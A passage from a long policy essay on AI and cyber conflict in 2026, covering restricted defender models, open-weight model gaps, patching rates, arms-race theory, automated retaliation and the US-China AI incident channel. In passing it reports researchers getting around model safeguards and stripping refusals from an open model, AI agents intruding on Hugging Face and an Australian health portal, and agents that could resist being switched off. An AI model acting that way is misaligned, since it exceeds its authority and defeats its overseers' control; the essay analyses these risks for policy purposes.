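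Individuals have less recourse when something goes wrong. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user wrote that he had used Daybreak Blue for over a month, lost access through a technical fault that OpenAI confirmed, and then failed the new identity check. Support staff told him they couldn't restore his earlier approval. This is only one user's account, but a defender who relies on such a service needs a backup.

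### How long the head start lasts

The head start ends when attackers can get a model as good as the one trusted defenders have. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the length of this head start in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then matched each open-weight model to an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between their releases.

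The institute concluded that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its tests of models from most of 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks but did worse on the simulated network than a closed model seven months older. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models look strong on narrow tests but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the comparison. The institute is more cautious, because it can't tell whether a model stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it couldn't follow a long plan.

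If the 4-to-7-month gap held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equal should have appeared between August and November 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. At first it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but by October anyone could download the model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on flaws in the Chrome browser, the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

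By that measure the lead lasted about four months. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts GLM-5.3 further behind on an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI. The gap also varies by skill. In a joint British and American test in July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 never achieved full control in 41 exploit tasks, while the American models did so in about 20 (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

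Open-weight models have to catch up again each time a new closed model is released. With its safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, solved a harder simulated network in every completed run, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. If the same gap holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, though the institute warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat such large jumps.

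Members who join later also get a shorter head start. Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview for about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, while the group that joined in June had it for about ten weeks.

### Whether defenders can use it in time

During the head start, a software maker has to find and repair a flaw, and its customers have to install the patch. ARPA-H, the US health research agency that worked with DARPA on the AI Cyber Challenge, puts the average time to patch in health care at 491 days, more than twice as long as even a seven-month lead.

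Suppose the maker takes 60 days to find and repair a flaw, and each unpatched machine is equally likely to get the patch on any later day. If installing takes *D* days on average, the share of machines with the patch when a head start of *H* days ends is

**1 − e^(−(H − 60)/D)**

| Average time to install (D) | Patched after 4 months | Patched after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 86% | 99% |
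| 90 days | 49% | 81% |
| 491 days | 12% | 26% |

A few machines that nobody updates for years can greatly raise the average patching time, so a typical hospital may do better than the last row shows. But faster patching would still help it more than an extra three months of secrecy. If hospitals could install patches in 90 days, about half their machines would be safe after a four-month lead, far more than after a seven-month lead at the present speed.

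Publishing a patch shortens the defenders' lead, because an attacker who works backwards from it may need only a weaker model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test from October in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox patches into working exploits before users could receive the patches. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In an earlier study of Firefox, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the median delay between a patch's publication and its release to users was 19 days, after which Firefox updates itself. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which shortens this delay whatever model the attacker has.

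### The dispute over open-weight models

The Open Secure AI Alliance argues that defenders need tools they can run and adapt themselves. UK AISI recognises that a company running its own model can keep its data on its own machines, adjust the model to its work, and rely on it without fearing that a provider will change or withdraw it. Such models can also be cheaper. One run of the institute's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small company checking its own network would benefit from that low price just as a criminal would.

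Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that open access may help attackers more where attack is easier than defence. A criminal can use a new exploit immediately, for example, while a hospital may need months to install the patch. Other work favours the defender. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read the log of an intrusion into its systems, the attacker had no comparable use for that ability. But a general model can do both kinds of work, so nobody can release only the abilities that favour defence.

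Each side can point to the events of 2026. Supporters of open models cite the attack on Hugging Face, where the commercial models refused to help and the attacking agents belonged to a company that keeps its best models closed. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. One successful investigation shows that defenders sometimes need an open model, but not how many attacks such models prevent or assist.

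Opponents of open-weight models point out that Anthropic could ban the GTG-1002 spies, but nobody can cut off a model running on a criminal's own machine. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways around the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies that run closed models can fix such gaps. With the open-weight GLM-5.3, however, Anthropic's researchers made an altered copy that refused fewer requests and still did most ordinary tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and gains if customers distrust open-weight models, but the British and American institutes also found that safeguards did little to restrain the ones they tested.

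It is still uncertain how much harm the open release of a strong model would do. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in early autumn that even an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine, because GLM-5.3 had come out and little had changed. The PHP flaws and a run of other serious disclosures followed weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely defends his view, but says he is nervous about it and that "fine" may be the wrong word for the costly changes ahead. He rightly points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack, but a month or two without a disaster is weak evidence that such a release is safe.

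### What the choice of models in ARTEX shows

The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly connected it to DeepSeek's Flash models, which shows that many attackers consider these models good enough. Tests by the evaluation company Vals support that judgement. Vals had models break into simulated corporate networks, and DeepSeek's achieved 73% of the objectives for $2 to $3 an attempt, while GPT-6 Sol, with Daybreak access, achieved 81% for $17 to $46, according to Mediafax. OpenAI has stronger models than Sol, so this comparison doesn't measure the whole gap between the two companies.

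The FBI's finding doesn't show that open weights made the attacks possible, because DeepSeek also sells access to its models over the internet. DeepSeek could close the account of an attacker who used a model that way.

An attacker who uses a Chinese model isn't necessarily Chinese, since anyone may choose it for its price. Its use is a helpful warning sign only if legitimate users choose it less often than attackers do. If 70% of criminal ARTEX users and 70% of honest ones connect it to DeepSeek, knowing the model doesn't help a defender distinguish between them. Removing DeepSeek's models might raise attackers' costs, but many could switch to another cheap model or use stolen keys for an American one.

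### Small organisations and volunteer maintainers

A clinic with no security staff gains little from being allowed to use a powerful model, because nobody there has time to run it or act on what it finds. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations that concludes companies are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, as attackers find flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

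OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and non-profits. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reported the offer on 7 September, so it should run until about March 2027. Much of the value is OpenAI's own product, and registering guarantees neither money nor access, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*. Six months of credits would also run out long before an organisation that takes 491 days to patch had finished.

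Volunteer maintainers can apply to both companies as individuals, but they must prove who they are. Anthropic asks for government identification and may ask for a live photograph, which could deter programmers who work under a pseudonym. Users on its free plan cannot join the programme, although maintainers can seek help through a separate open-source scheme.

Volunteer maintainers may benefit more from finished patches than from access to the strongest AI. In a project called Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits check the findings and write patches before a maintainer sees them. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 issues in 65 projects and 661 patches produced. Maintainers accepted 458 of those patches, which is 69% of the patches and equal to 24% of the number of issues. By early November, 12% of Anthropic's reports to maintainers had been patched. The two companies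 count differently and chose different projects, so these figures don't prove that OpenAI's method is twice as good. But a volunteer can plausibly deal with a tested patch faster than with a report alone.

### Countries that depend on another state's decision

American companies own the strongest restricted models and run them on computers they control. If the US government ordered a company to stop serving a foreign hospital or ministry, the customer would lose the model at once and have no copy of it. The US government already has a say in the highest tier of Anthropic's programme. An unofficial guide, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, says that in September only American organisations could get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's October rules put that model in every tier and accept passports and national identity cards, which suggests that at least some foreigners may now apply.

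Formal export controls have so far treated closed and open models differently. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not those of open-weight models. In May 2025 the next administration announced it would withdraw the rule.

There is also no sign of a general American ban on using Chinese open-weight models in late 2026. Epoch AI, an American group, published its exploit tests of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on 29 October. In 2025 Australia and several US states, including Texas and New York, barred DeepSeek's app, but only from government devices and mainly to protect official data. Such bans don't affect the copies that criminals already have.

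A country without its own frontier developer can rent access to an American model, which another government may cut off, or run a Chinese open-weight model, which is some months behind but can't be withdrawn. It can reduce the risk by using the American model while it has access and keeping a tested open-weight model in reserve, as Hugging Face now advises companies to do.

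## Arms races and escalation between states

Governments compete for better AI partly because their rivals do, as in any arms race. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China can give much the same reason for trying to catch up.

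### Richardson's model

Between the world wars, the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with two equations. Let *x* and *y* be what two states spend on arms each year:

**yearly change in x = k₁·y − a₁·x + g₁**

**yearly change in y = k₂·x − a₂·y + g₂**

Each *k* measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's spending, and each *a* measures how strongly the burden of its own spending holds it back. Each *g* stands for other motives, such as an old grievance.

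If the second state permanently spends $1 billion more, the first eventually adds *k₁/a₁* billion, and the second answers with *k₂/a₂* times that. The answers get smaller each round, and spending settles, if

**a₁·a₂ > k₁·k₂**

Take two identical states with *a* = 0.5 and *g* = $1 billion, so that *a₁·a₂* = 0.25.

| Reaction to the rival (*k*) | *k₁·k₂* | Yearly spending by each state |
|---|---|---|
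| 0 | 0 | Settles at $2 billion |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | Settles at $10 billion |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | Settles at $20 billion |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | Never settles. From $2 billion it reaches $23 billion in ten years and $79 billion in twenty |

One state can stop the race by reacting less. If the first state keeps *k₁* = 0.6 and the second lowers *k₂* to 0.3, spending settles at about $16 billion for the first and $11 billion for the second, so the second has to accept that its rival will spend more.

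Researchers have had mixed results comparing the model with real military budgets. It fits cyber weapons even less well, because states keep them secret and each must react to a guess about what its rival has. If each state in the second row overestimates the other's spending by half, its *k* of 0.4 works like 0.6, and a race that would have settled never settles. A state can correct a rival's wrong guess about its tanks by parading them, but if it reveals an exploit, the rival will patch the flaw.

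Spending is also a poor measure of what a state can do. An exploit that cost $1 million may become worthless overnight when a software maker fixes the flaw. And the model treats all spending as equally threatening, whether a state uses the money to repair its own computers or to break into somebody else's.

### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, so the other takes similar steps. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell preparation for defence from preparation for attack. The political scientist Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that computer networks come close to this worst case.

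He argues that states have to prepare serious attacks well in advance. Hackers may need months to get into a power grid and learn how it works, so a state that wants the option of shutting one down in a crisis has to break in long beforehand. A state that only wants to protect itself also has a reason to break in, because the best place to learn what a rival's hackers are planning is on their own computers. Dutch journalists reported in 2018 that their country's intelligence service had broken into a Russian group's computers in 2014, watched the group attack the US State Department and warned the Americans.

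If the Russians had found the Dutch on their machines, they could not have known the purpose was defensive, because access that lets a spy copy files often lets a saboteur delete them. A cautious government therefore assumes the worst and breaks into more of its rival's networks to find out what is going on. The rival may discover those intrusions and draw the same conclusion.

The choice of target sometimes reveals an intruder's purpose. In 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of power and water companies. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing for sabotage, because a water company has few secrets worth stealing. China denied involvement. States have also tolerated a great deal of spying without treating it as preparation for war. Buchanan shows how the dilemma can arise, but it is hard to establish how often it drives governments'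 secret decisions.

AI could make an intruder's intentions harder to read. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes small AI models that intruders leave on a machine to make decisions there without further orders. Such a model could read thousands of files and send back only the important ones. An analyst who finds ordinary malware can usually work out from its code what it was built to do. That would be much harder with a model that chooses its next step based on what it finds.

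### Which defences look threatening

The table ranks defensive measures from least to most threatening.

| Measure | How it looks to a rival | Likely effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one's own systems | Some of its ways in have closed | Small, though it may search for new ones |
| Detectors and decoys on one's own network | Its intruders are more likely to get caught | Small |
| Searching common software for flaws | The finder may report the flaws or keep them as weapons | Calming if the finder reports them, otherwise it feeds the race |
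| Entering a rival's network to watch | The same as preparation for an attack | Feeds the race |
| Disabling a rival's systems before it attacks | An attack | Feeds it strongly |
| Retaliating automatically | An attack could come at any moment, even by mistake | Feeds it strongly and could start a conflict |

Patching can even help a rival, as the PHP fix did by protecting Chinese websites as well as American ones. When a state reports a flaw in shared software, it gives up a weapon, and everybody can see that it has done so. Britain's planned Cyber Shield belongs mostly in the upper rows of the table, provided its agents stay inside the networks of the organisations that control them.

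A very strong defence could worry a rival, because a state that no longer fears retaliation can attack more freely. Critics of missile shields have long made this argument. The argument is weaker for computer networks, because no large country is close to making its networks safe from attack.

### Automatic retaliation and MonsterMind

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former contractor who had leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told the journalist James Bamford of *Wired* about a program called MonsterMind. Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) quotes Bamford's description. The software would watch internet traffic for patterns that indicated a foreign attack and block it from entering the country. Older programs could do that too, but MonsterMind would also counterattack "with no human involvement".

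This claim is still unconfirmed. The NSA declined to discuss the specifics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, which described the program as "in the works". SecurityWeek attributed the story to a leaked document, but most accounts rely on the interview. *Wired*'s own news report, by Zetter (2014), called the details scant and said only that the system "could be used" for retaliatory strikes. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the NSA was building a system that would retaliate by itself or one that people could use to retaliate, if it was building either.

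Whether or not MonsterMind existed, a system that automatically strikes back at the apparent source of an attack could hit the wrong country, because attackers usually route their traffic through computers in other countries. Snowden gave the example of someone in China who makes an attack seem to come from Russia, so that the United States ends up "shooting back at a Russian hospital".

Attackers have planted false clues about who they are. In February 2018 hackers disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, using software that contained traces pointing to North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack. A program that matched the traces against a list of known attackers could have retaliated against the wrong country within seconds.

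If nine in ten of a system's alarms are true, and it names the right source for nine in ten of the real attacks, only 81% of its counterattacks will hit the attacker. After ten counterattacks, there is an 88% chance that it has hit at least one innocent party.

A second objection to automatic retaliation comes from the earlier break-even point for acting without human approval, *C/(L + C)*. When the action is a counterattack, *L*, the loss avoided by not waiting, is usually small, because blocking the traffic already protects the network and the counterattack can wait an hour. *C*, the harm caused by a mistake, might include a war. If *C* is 100 times *L*, the system has to be right more than 99% of the time.

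A flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked machines is a harder case, because blocking it may not be enough and disabling the machines that direct it helps the defender. But those machines often belong to people who don't know about the hijacking, so a human should still decide whether to disable them.

### When two automated systems react to each other

If two states both automate retaliation, one mistake can set off a series of attacks. Suppose state A's program wrongly blames a server in state B for an attack and disables the server. State B's program correctly detects this as an attack and disables one of A's systems in return. Every later alarm on both sides is also correct, so a better detector wouldn't stop the exchange.

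A harmless example from 2011 shows how such a loop grows. Two booksellers on Amazon let software price their copies of a textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and one copy reached $23.7 million before anybody intervened. Neither rule was absurd by itself, but as in Richardson's model, the prices kept rising because the product of the two multipliers was greater than one.

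The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 was faster and did more damage. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, an investment fund used a program to sell contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, to about 9% below the previous day's close, and most of the fall happened within minutes.

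An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price stopped falling, and most shares had recovered within about 15 minutes. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Researchers still disagree about what contributed most to the fall. A trader in London later pleaded guilty to deceiving other traders' programs, on that day and others, by placing orders he never meant to fill.

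The crash shows that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted, faster than people can respond, and that false signals can make it worse. But the comparison with conflict between states breaks down in several places:

- An exchange can pause trading for everyone, but nobody can do that to two hostile states.
- It can also cancel trades afterwards. Nobody can cancel a blackout that has cut power to a hospital.
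- Traders all saw the same prices, whereas each state would see only part of what was happening.
- A trading program can sell thousands of times a second, but a program that retaliates needs a way into each target, and would soon use up those its owner had prepared.

The last difference makes a long automatic exchange less likely than the crash suggests, at least for now. That difference will shrink if AI agents become able to find new ways into well-defended networks within minutes. We can't estimate from the crash how likely such an exchange is, but the crash is a reason to build in automatic pauses. A state could program its own system to stop after one action and wait for a person.

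### Why cyber operations have rarely led to war

States have attacked each other's computers for decades, and Just Security notes that this has rarely caused serious escalation. After the United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's centrifuges with Stuxnet, hackers whom American prosecutors tied to Iran flooded US banks' websites with traffic, which many analysts saw as retaliation. Neither attack led to military strikes. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems, apparently as a substitute for force.

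The clearest exceptions occurred when fighting was already under way. In May 2019, during an exchange of rockets and air strikes, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas's hackers were using.

Public attitudes may be part of the explanation. In a survey experiment published in 2019 by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were much less willing to use force in response to a cyberattack than to a physical attack, even when they thought the two were of comparable size. Most cyber operations also kill nobody, and the victim can keep quiet about them, which leaves its government free not to respond.

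Just Security gives another reason, which is that people have run these operations, calibrated them carefully, and been able to pause or abort them. AI could weaken that reason. The article examines future agents that could do the work of tens of experienced hackers over several months, on a budget of at least a million dollars. It argues that such agents probably won't change states' basic reluctance to escalate, but will allow more frequent attacks on military systems and fail in ways people understand less well. An attack might spread further than intended, or a state might mistake it for an attack on the systems that control its nuclear weapons. According to the article, operators could also lose control of an agent, because the abilities it needs to survive in a hostile network would help it resist being switched off.

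The risk of a crisis also grows with the number of operations. If each operation had a one in 10,000 chance of starting a serious crisis, 1,000 operations a year would carry about a 10% chance of at least one crisis that year. If AI let states carry out 10,000 a year, the chance would rise to 63%, even though no single operation had become more dangerous. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real rate, but states that have avoided crises at one volume of operations have less reason to expect the same at ten times that volume.

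A shortage of skilled people has limited the volume of cyberattacks. Just Security cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who found that Russian cyberattacks on Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as Russia used up what it had prepared. AI agents would ease that shortage.

States have also begun to combine cyber operations with military force more openly. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) advertises the skill of American cyber operators by describing how the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, left adversaries "blind and uncomprehending". A government that finds an intruder in its air-defence network now has more reason to fear that an air attack will follow.

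### What governments announced in 2026

The White House published the strategy in March. It promises to promote AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption", and to defeat adversaries "before they breach our networks and systems". Much of this belongs near the bottom of the table above. The strategy also says American responses will not be confined to cyberspace. It is too short to settle details such as which actions an agent may take without a person's approval.

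The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. The previous administration's 2023 strategy also called for campaigns to disrupt attackers. The larger change is the commitment to use AI agents for disruption, which Just Security interprets as a shift from treating AI as a security tool to also treating agents as instruments of attack.

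The strategy also offers companies incentives to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes two possible meanings. The government may want companies to hack back at their attackers, which could break the law and invite further attacks. Or it may want more of the existing partnerships in which technology companies help the authorities shut down criminals' servers. Under the first reading, a foreign government could find an American company's agent in its networks and be unable to tell whether Washington had sent it.

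In a June warning, the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the heads of six agencies asked organisations to disconnect systems that needn't be exposed, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment, restrict access and rehearse their response to a break-in. They also encouraged the use of AI to find flaws and monitor unusual behaviour. None of these measures requires entering anyone else's network, so they give a rival little reason to respond. The United States signed the statement three months after publishing its more aggressive strategy. It can follow both, but a rival planning for the worst will pay more attention to the strategy.

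China's public statements stress human control. In Washington in September, President Xi Jinping said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November he called for closer coordination to prevent security risks from AI, according to China's state news agency, cited in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Neither statement commits China to limiting its own hacking.

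### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a separate, regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI. The channel is meant to help calm serious incidents, but the announcement did not specify when it would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side must tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

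On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Veja reported that day that officials still had to settle the details of the channel.

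The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*). In the vaguer Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. So far the only basis for the agreement is Bessent's description of a conversation. The agreement he described goes further than the November 2024 statement, in which President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

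One of Bessent's two phrases is also narrower than the other. An automatic counterattack on a foreign server is a military decision if a military system makes it, but few people would call it a major military action. Under the narrower phrase, both states could build something like MonsterMind.

### Deciding when to use the channel

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

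Australia says an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government's health data portals. Triolo's threshold would have covered that incident if the portal had been Chinese, but a threshold that low could produce so many warnings that officials stop reading them carefully. Chan's threshold would produce few warnings, and some would arrive after the damage. A compromise would be to send technical staff a routine notice of every unauthorised entry into a government or infrastructure network, and to call political leaders only about serious harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would have any incident that touches nuclear command systems brought to both leaders quickly.

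A government also can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were responsible until a week after Hugging Face had expelled the intruders. Triolo therefore argues that both countries first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents.

The receiving government then has to believe the warning, even though a state that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. The sender can make the warning more credible by sharing information that would spoil a deliberate attack, such as the addresses the agent is using and the accounts it has created. That would help the victim expel the agent, but it might also reveal how the sender's best AI works. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on protecting such information.

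Existing hotlines have a mixed record. In 2016 the United States used a cyber-incident hotline to warn Russia against interfering in the US election. In February 2023, after shooting down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, but China declined. A hotline is most useful when both sides want to avoid a crisis, but it can't make them want to. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows.

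### Proposed limits and how to check them

Just Security doubts that a complete ban on autonomous attacking agents would work, because states gain too much from them and past attempts at cyber arms control have had little success. It proposes narrower limits instead.

One safeguard is to require senior officials to approve any high-risk operation by such an agent, based on a written risk assessment. A state would give up little by applying this rule to retaliation, which can usually wait. It can also adopt the rule alone, since doing so protects it from starting a conflict by mistake, whatever its rival does. But officials need enough time and evidence to be able to refuse. Approvals as hasty as those the Israeli officers described giving when they used Lavender would add little protection.

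States could also declare some targets off limits. A proposal in Just Security calls on them to promise not to use these AI agents against nuclear command and communications, and to confirm that existing norms against attacking civilian infrastructure apply to agents too. Every nuclear state benefits if its rivals don't panic about their own weapons. Programming an agent to keep the promise is harder than making the promise, because some satellites and radars serve both nuclear and ordinary forces, and a computer inside a foreign network may carry no sign of what it controls. The agent would need a list of permitted networks and would have to stop when it reached anything else.

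Checking a rival's compliance is the hardest problem. States can count missile silos in satellite images, and inspectors can watch engineers dismantle a warhead. But anyone can copy a program in seconds, and the same AI model can repair a flaw or exploit it, depending on its instructions. An inspector could hash an agent's files and confirm a year later that they hadn't changed, but the hash wouldn't show whether the state was running a second agent somewhere else. A state would also hesitate to show inspectors its exploits, since the inspectors could help their own government patch the flaws those exploits use.

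A rule that a person must approve each counterattack is just as hard to check from outside. If a counterattack comes within a second, the victim can be fairly sure that no person approved that particular strike, but a slow one doesn't show that a person did, because a program can be set to delay.

Limits on targets are easier to check than limits on software, because the victim can find traces of a violation on its own machines. The victim will miss some intrusions and may blame the wrong state, but it doesn't need the rival's permission to look. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to help its companies. The security company FireEye, which investigated break-ins for its customers, reported in 2016 that it was seeing far fewer break-ins by Chinese groups. The decline had begun about a year before the agreement, so the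 agreement can't be the only cause. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.
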